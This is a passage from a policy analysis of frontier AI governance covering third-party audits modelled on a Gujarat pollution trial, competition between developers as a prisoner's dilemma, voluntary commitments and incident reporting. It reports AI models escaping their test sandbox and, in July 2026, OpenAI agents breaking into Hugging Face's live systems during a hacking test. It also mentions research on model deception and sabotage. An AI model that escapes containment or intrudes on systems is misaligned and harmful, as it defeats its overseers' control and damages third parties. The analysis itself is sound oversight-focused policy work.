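The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. All four economists behind the trial belong to J-PAL, a research network. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due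 to chance. When the economists capped a few extreme readings, the fall in average pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients even if engineers checked its work. A plant could also bribe its auditor if there were no checks, and the higher fee would then achieve little.

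Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator can influence the choice. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the state also adopted random checks and took control of fees away from plants and auditors. J-PAL reports no measurement of how well the statewide version works.

### From factories to AI models

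Gujarat's old audit system had certification, rotation and a penalty for false reports, but misreporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors. A law that licenses AI auditors but lets developers choose and pay them would rely on much the same protections, so it could have the same problem.

The backchecks are harder to copy for AI. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure it at the same pipe ten days later. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for AI that are detailed enough to audit against. If two teams disagree about whether a model can plan a cyberattack, the team that found less may have been lenient or less skilled at drawing out the model's abilities. An honest auditor could therefore lose an accuracy bonus.

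A backcheck could still show that an AI audit missed a dangerous capability. If the second team gets the model to do something that the first team reported it could not do, the first report was wrong, whatever the reason. If neither team succeeds, the model may still have the capability.

Random assignment requires enough auditors to draw from. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served the plants in the sample. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. They estimate that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise. Apollo mainly studies deception, so randomly assigning it to assess safeguards against bioweapons would waste its skills. It could subcontract the biology work, but it would then have to find and supervise the right experts.

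The same shortage makes ordinary independence rules hard to apply. In other industries, a client may count as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that divided its work equally between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would earn 20% of its fees from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

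The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator's power to fine plants or cut off their electricity, which gave them reason to fear an accurate report. Better incentives for AI auditors would make their reports more truthful, but developers would have less reason to act on those reports if no authority could respond to a bad one.

### What the auditor checks

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315 is an audit of compliance. Such an audit checks whether the developer followed its own rules, without judging the rules themselves. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. If she is right, the conflict of interest remains, because the developer writes the standard that the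 auditor applies. She contrasts this with financial auditing, where a separate non-profit board writes the accounting rules under federal oversight.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Each organisation would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this better than fixing technical standards in law, because the methods can improve as the science advances.

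The White House Accord is less demanding. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, signatories must set up "robust internal controls" to monitor their models and empower an internal team to carry them out. An external auditor evaluates whether they have done so. Cato welcomes the flexibility but asks which agency or document would determine whether the controls are robust. Until that is settled, the decision will largely rest with the developer and the auditor it has picked.

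Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and take most of the company's statements at face value. They might find no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but they could not detect deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors work for months, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. They might reproduce the company's capability tests and confirm that it followed its rules for releasing the model. The two highest levels would involve continuous monitoring and could expose most attempts at deception, but they are not yet feasible.

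### Payment, choice, access and publication

The designs also differ in how much control they leave to the developer.

| Design | Choice of auditor and payment | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard contract terms to prevent shopping; no payment tied to results; research into other sources of funding | Access grows with the level of assurance; public gets a summary or redacted report |
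| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developer engages an evaluator; agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random; a common fund could pay them | Evaluator sees the most capable models and unredacted reports, and publishes its own review |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer retains and may pay the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other | Public gets a redacted report, which also goes to federal officials and participating states |
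| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developer retains an organisation with a federal licence | Organisation sees unredacted records at any time; it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer retains an independent auditor | The law sets rules on access and reporting |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer decides whether to commission an audit; the state sets registration and independence rules for auditors | A court can consider the audit if someone sues |
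| White House Accord | Developer chooses any external auditor; no government licence | A committee of the developer's board reviews the auditor's reports |

The entries for the FRONTIER Act come from the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office and LegiScan's July text of the bill. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* summarises the Illinois rules on access and reporting. The Illinois and California laws leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

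Anthropic's framework comes closest to the Gujarat reforms because it lists both random assignment and pooled funding, though only as options, and random assignment particularly for high-stakes cases. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, and evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

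A ban on payment by results leaves most of the conflict in place, because an auditor that receives the same fee for a good or bad report still wants the developer to hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on such models. They would require someone other than the developer to pay only from the third level of assurance upwards, so the developer could still pay at the two levels they recommend for now.

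The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing to keep verification organisations independent. Before granting a licence, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and the applicant would have to disclose its funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the organisations remained independent.

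An organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put warnings in writing, and perhaps to issue unnecessary ones. Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, praises the power to revoke licences when a verifier's work fails in practice. The threat of losing a licence is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before a failure exposed it.

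How much an honest auditor can accomplish depends on its access to the company and its freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count a refusal of access against the company unless it has a good reason. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would have to state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk. It could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review, while keeping confidential information secret. The freedom to publish matters most when the developer is trying to pressure the evaluator.

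### Require audits now, or wait?

One argument for requiring audits now is that voluntary ones may miss the developers that most need them. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have established relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. A mandate would also give evaluators a reason to hire and train people, since they could expect customers. If lawmakers wait for a disaster, they will repeat the history of drug regulation. The United States required approval of new drugs only after the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

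Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably already cover most frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at the lowest level. METR saw an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Several supporters of a mandate have something to gain from it. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and some of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would get more work under a mandate. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already works with outside evaluators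 would have to change less than some of its rivals. These interests are a reason to look closely at the opposing view, though they don't make the argument for a mandate wrong.

One view is that a mandate would create false assurance if it took effect before there were competent auditors. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a weak auditor catches one of the 10 and passes every safe model. Of the 99 models that pass, 9 are dangerous, or about 9.1%. If the public believes that the auditor catches nine out of 10, it will think that only about 1.1% of the approved models are dangerous. The audit makes the public slightly safer if nobody becomes less careful because of it. But a hospital or an insurer that relies on the 1.1% figure may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Under California's SB 813, a weak audit could also help a developer defend itself in court.

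Gujarat's original system resembled this. The state made audits mandatory, price competition drove fees below the cost of doing the work, and the regulator came to treat reviewing the reports as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the requirement because the regulator was not following up on the reports. The trial suggests that a mandate can be fixed later, although Gujarat took almost 20 years to do it.

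Some audits are much more likely than others to give false assurance. A competent auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, tested the version it released, and followed its own release procedure. These checks depend more on access and patience than on a mature science of AI risk, and a report that clearly states what the auditor did not examine is unlikely to mislead an expert reader. Requiring auditors to judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate is much riskier, because two honest auditors could apply different standards and both call the result an audit.

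Delaying audit requirements can be a compromise while qualified assessors are scarce, and the deadlines vary widely. Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, while the FRONTIER Act would require the first compliance audits within a year of enactment. Anthropic's framework would give developers only six months to engage an evaluator, although Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice instead requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. This avoids forcing developers to hire incompetent assessors, but a developer that does not want to be examined has little reason to search hard for a qualified one.

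Under the FRONTIER Act, before licensing an evaluator, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. If the Under Secretary applied this test strictly, perhaps no evaluator would qualify today, and the very largest developers would have nobody they could lawfully hire. A lenient reading would give evaluators federal licences for methods that nobody has shown to work.

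## Competition and the record of voluntary commitments

A developer that understands its model's risks, wants to reduce them and employs honest assessors may still cut its safety work short because a rival is about to release a model. If every developer does this, they all take risks that none of them wants. This is a collective action problem, because each developer gains by cutting safety work short even though all would be better off if none did.

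### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose between careful testing, which takes months, and a quick release. The hypothetical numbers in the table stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its wish to avoid a disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | Developer 8, rival 8 | Developer 3, rival 10 |
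| **Developer is careless** | Developer 10, rival 3 | Developer 5, rival 5 |

If its rival is careful, a careless developer reaches customers first and gets a payoff of 10, instead of the 8 it would get by being careful. If its rival is careless, a developer gets 5 by being careless and 3 by being careful. Each developer does better by being careless in both cases, so both choose it and get 5, although both would have got 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

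A penalty of 3 for carelessness lowers the careless payoffs from 10 and 5 to 7 and 2. Care is then better whatever the rival does, so both developers take care and get 8, and neither pays the penalty. Better information would not change the outcome, because both developers already know all the payoffs. Exchanging promises would not change it either, because a developer that believes its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own.

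Any penalty above 2 has this effect if the regulator always detects carelessness. If it catches only half of the careless developers, the penalty must exceed 4. The penalty therefore has to be large relative to what a developer gains by cutting corners, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million may not be. With annualised revenue of about $65 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If it were found to have broken the law, lost customers or contracts might cost it more than the fine.

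This problem gives developers a reason to want the penalty, unlike an externality, because the careless outcome is worse for them too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), writes that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments." But agreement among developers does not prove that a rule would benefit the public. Two companies might also prefer a slower race because they could charge more for the models they already sell.

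### When care survives without a law

In the game, the developers choose only once, customers reward speed more than care, and nobody can enforce an agreement. Real developers release one model after another, so a developer that is careless with one may face consequences later.

Suppose they play every year, and each stays careful until it catches the other being careless, after which both are careless for good. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Care brings 8 every year, while carelessness brings 10 once and 5 a year from then on. Care pays if

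8 ≥ 10 × (1 − *δ*) + 5 × *δ*

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.4. A company that expects to be in business for decades easily meets that condition. But if carelessness takes two years to come to light, *δ* must be at least 0.63. A developer that puts a 70% chance on this being the last round that matters, perhaps because the winner will gain an unbeatable lead, gives next year a weight of at most 0.3. Care then breaks down even if everyone would notice the carelessness at once. With more developers it becomes more fragile, since one careless company can set off the rest.

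Customers can also change the game by avoiding careless developers. If enough of them do, the payoff from being careless against a careful rival might fall from 10 to 7. A developer then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or careless. With the other numbers unchanged, care is the better choice if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. An outside check could provide that assurance without any penalty.

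OpenAI said in an essay of November 30, 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to the summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), believes that companies can benefit from being careful because it improves their reputation, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media, but accepts that competition also pushes standards down. The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but it works only for practices that recruits know and care about. Amodei's account of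 its strength is also a defence of his company's strategy.

### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers independently looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

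The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

The scores also varied by type of commitment.

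| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have testers attack the models before release | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
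| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for protecting model weights because it treats one company, Palantir, inconsistently. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received full credit for marking them. The average among the eight that do was 84%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company that met an indicator would have done so without the commitment. The result is strong evidence that the public could not verify the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

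### Did they keep the promises that pay?

The commitment on public reporting is the fairest test of whether commercial interest explains the pattern, because all of its indicators concern publication. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the product. Only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Fifteen described unsuitable uses for their models, which may help a company if a customer later complains.

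Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their testers had covered every risk area named in the commitment. They were also the only two that had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

Commercial interest does not explain all the scores. Developers have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable property, yet the commitment to do so scored lowest. The most likely reason is that companies protect their weights more than they say. The commitment to help with problems such as medicine or climate change averaged only 35%, although such work would be good publicity. Vague wording may matter as much as self-interest, because it was often unclear what a company had to do. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children through its work with two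 child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that bear more directly on competition. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The signatories included the leading American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

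The promise to publish has had a visible but uneven effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks. Some of those, such as Nvidia, were not among the original 16 signatories, so fewer than 12 of the 16 are on the list. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and said it would finish within three months, but took until August.

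Outsiders can check whether a developer has a safety framework, but they can check whether the developer keeps its promise to hold back a model only if it admits reaching the limit it set for itself.

### Anthropic changes its pledge

Until February 2026, the best-known promise of this kind was Anthropic's. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it fell behind on safety, whatever its rivals did.

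Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version of Anthropic's pledge let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From the second version onwards, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On the forum LessWrong, readers of Karnofsky's post about the change still disagree about whether the company had implied that it would pause alone.

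Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), citing the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

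The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights has become a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
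- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's second promise about competitors is a form of conditional cooperation, like staying careful as long as the rival does. But one competitor with poor safeguards anywhere in the industry would release Anthropic from it, and so would a lack of good evidence about a competitor that was in fact careful. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, the situation in which the game predicts carelessness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a section on commitments related to competitors.

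Anthropic's reasoning follows from the game, but it also relieves the company of a potentially very expensive obligation. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, expected some people to be upset and noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it.

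Some critics object mainly to the breach of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines how far Anthropic went back on its promises. This matters for competition between developers because a promise influences rivals only if they expect the company to keep it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They value its new risk reports, which cover some models in internal use and explain why the company went ahead. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding this transparency. They argue that a developer that believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation, and in the spring they thought Anthropic was doing too little.

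Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a published list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding, and it grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. Anthropic had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method that was as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026. The early finish suggests that a non-binding goal can direct effort, at least where the work does not put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

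### Developers that held back in 2026

Several events later that year fit the game poorly, because developers slowed down when no law required it.

In August OpenAI paused some training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. According to Axios, training aimed at deployment stopped for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

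In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Later that month it dropped its plan to release the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the new model had done worse in safety tests.

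Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if safety work falls behind. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei described earlier setbacks in launching models as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

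These decisions show that competition does not always defeat restraint. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that developers under competition hold back only when it serves their own interests, since OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that threatened the company itself. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment can expose its developer to lawsuits, and a model that does badly on safety tests may also be a bad product. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the company was also under pressure, because days before its shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

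The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the announcement did not visibly hurt it with investors. They may have thought that six weeks mattered little or that caution would prevent something worse, but one morning's trading is not enough to distinguish those reasons from the effect of other news, such as rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

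The pauses were also short compared with what the companies say is needed. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter trial may simply be a sensible first step, but the difference is roughly what one would expect if waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage only when its competitors don't wait too.

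Public pauses are also a biased sample, because developers usually have reason to announce that they held back, and have reason to say nothing when they should have held back but did not. Developers can also scale back promises made in good faith when keeping them becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising outside evaluators the same access as employees, but says neither has fully provided it, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

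### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealings with the public.

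Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, with other chemical companies. In a paper published in 2000, they found that dirtier companies were more likely to join and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They blamed the lack of explicit sanctions. The programme did not then require outside inspection, so a company could benefit from its reputation without doing the work. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, found that taking part raised pollution from members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

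The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating that the programme had cut them by more than two-thirds. Both estimates depend on statistical methods for separating the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. If both are right, the contrast fits the commercial explanation, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours.

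Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other operators inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and INPO's reports affect the plant's insurance premiums. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

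Pressure from peers was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concludes that INPO's authority depended on the federal regulator behind it.

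INPO was therefore stronger than early Responsible Care because it inspected its members, penalized bad results through insurance and embarrassment, and could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. Operators also had less reason to compete on safety. Most American utilities had a local monopoly in the 1980s, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, and they knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants.

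The safety record of US plants improved greatly during INPO's first decades, but federal rules became stricter over the same period. Since every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare them with. The case for INPO rests on history and the testimony of people in the industry, which is weaker evidence than the statistical case against early Responsible Care.

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers could all face strict rules after a disaster at one of them. But they differ in that they compete for the same customers and that no US agency can order them to stop training. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance and runs a system for sharing information among its members, but it has no public programme for inspecting or grading them. In that respect it looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO.

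### Could developers agree among themselves?

Developers could change the game's incentives by signing a contract that requires a careless developer to pay the other 3, but competition law may stand in the way. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even if they would win.

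When AI developers cooperate on safety, their antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, leaves each company free to compete. So does telling rivals about an accident or a near miss, if the companies leave out prices and release plans. An agreement to stop development when a test reaches a danger threshold is much riskier because it limits what the companies produce, as cartels do to raise prices.

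Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law if developers agree to pause together. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A developer's lawyer would have to distinguish that case before approving such a pause, though a narrow agreement tied to a measured risk would be easier to defend than a ban on price competition.

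The evidence that antitrust law has blocked useful cooperation is mostly statements by people who want the law clarified. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024, and that December the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Developers have still cooperated through the Frontier Model Forum, so fear of antitrust liability has not prevented all cooperation.

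Congress or the regulators could reduce the antitrust risk of safety agreements without requiring any safety practice. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to sue. A 1984 law limits the damages companies risk when they do research together and notify the government, though the law would probably help joint testing more than a joint pause. Congress could also create an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. A sensible one would cover only specific risks, exclude discussion of prices, and let new companies join on equal terms, since the largest developers could otherwise use a common standard to hold back smaller rivals.

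Even with permission, developers would still need to verify that the others complied. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on a capability limit until they can monitor their models better. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But Exame notes that developers test on different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its original score. No such agreement exists yet. OpenAI has said it will publish its own perplexity results over time, which would give rivals some assurance about its models, though OpenAI lacks that assurance about theirs.

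Better-designed promises would help too. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's business, and require a public report, for example after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions.

None of these measures can bind a developer that refuses to join. A domestic mandate could bind every developer within its jurisdiction, including those that signed nothing, but not foreign rivals outside it. Amodei's plan therefore combines American legislation with talks with China and limits on chip exports.

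## Incident reporting

Tests before release won't find every danger, so developers will discover some only when something goes wrong. Other companies need to know about these incidents. A rival may be about to run a test with the same flaw, and a company can look for damage if it knows a model broke into its systems. The developer gains little by telling them, because it has already learned the lesson. It may also lose contracts if it reports the incident, and the report may help someone sue it.

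Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million, of which $2 million is staff time and $28 million is business lost to rivals and compensation paid to the victim. The report would let four rivals fix the same flaw, preventing $5 million of expected damage at each. Society would gain $18 million, the $20 million of prevented damage minus the staff time, because the other $28 million only changes hands. But the developer would lose $30 million, so it stays silent. A report can therefore be worth requiring even when it costs the developer more than the damage it prevents.

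Unraveling is unlikely to solve this problem. Customers know that every model has some level of safety, so they can be suspicious of a developer that won't reveal it. But when a developer reports no incidents, they don't know whether it had any to report. If one developer in 20 has a serious incident each quarter and none of them reports it, a customer who hears nothing from a developer should put the chance that it had one that quarter at 5%, which is too low for silence to hurt the developer.

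Lawmakers have mostly made the simpler argument that the government needs to know about AI incidents. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) say that timely reports are essential for authorities to monitor new risks and respond. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants a national version. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* says the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with AI, although California's law was already in force.

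### Victims, regulators and the public

"Incident reporting" can mean telling the victim, a regulator or the public. A victim needs to hear within hours, while it can still cut off access and warn its own customers, but a short notice is enough. A regulator needs more detail to compare incidents across developers and decide whether to act. A public account lets outside experts learn from the failure and judge the developer's conduct, and it can wait until the developer has fixed the flaw.

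European data-protection law has separate rules for notifying regulators and notifying the people affected. A company that suffers a personal data breach must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours. It must tell the people whose data was breached only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, and then without undue delay.

In the United States, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act all direct incident reports to public authorities, but none requires a developer to notify a company attacked by its model. State data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally put the duty to notify on the company that held the data. If a developer's model broke into a hospital's records, the hospital would have to tell its patients, but it might not know about the intrusion.

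OpenAI, through Lehane, has proposed that developers give prompt written notice when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the hospital intrusion if it happened during a test, but not a failed attempt or an intrusion by a released model working for a customer. In the customer's case, the developer may have the only complete record of what the model did.

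### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped the test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) gives the dates of the two announcements.

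| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents probably carried out the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models' involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish detailed reports |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own models, and disclosed this publicly about a day later. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection. If the reporting period had started on July 20, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, a seven-day deadline on July 27 and a 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI disclosed before all three, so none would have made it report sooner.

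The episode is weak evidence that developers report incidents without a mandate. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and OpenAI risked looking far worse if someone else traced the attack to its models. It had much less to lose by speaking than a developer that alone knows about an incident. The reports of August 26 are more impressive, because OpenAI could have published only a short statement.

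### A duty to report needs a duty to look

A reporting duty does nothing until someone notices the incident. Suppose a developer's monitoring catches half of its serious incidents, its staff recognise four in five of those as reportable, and it reports nine in ten of the ones they recognise. The regulator then hears about

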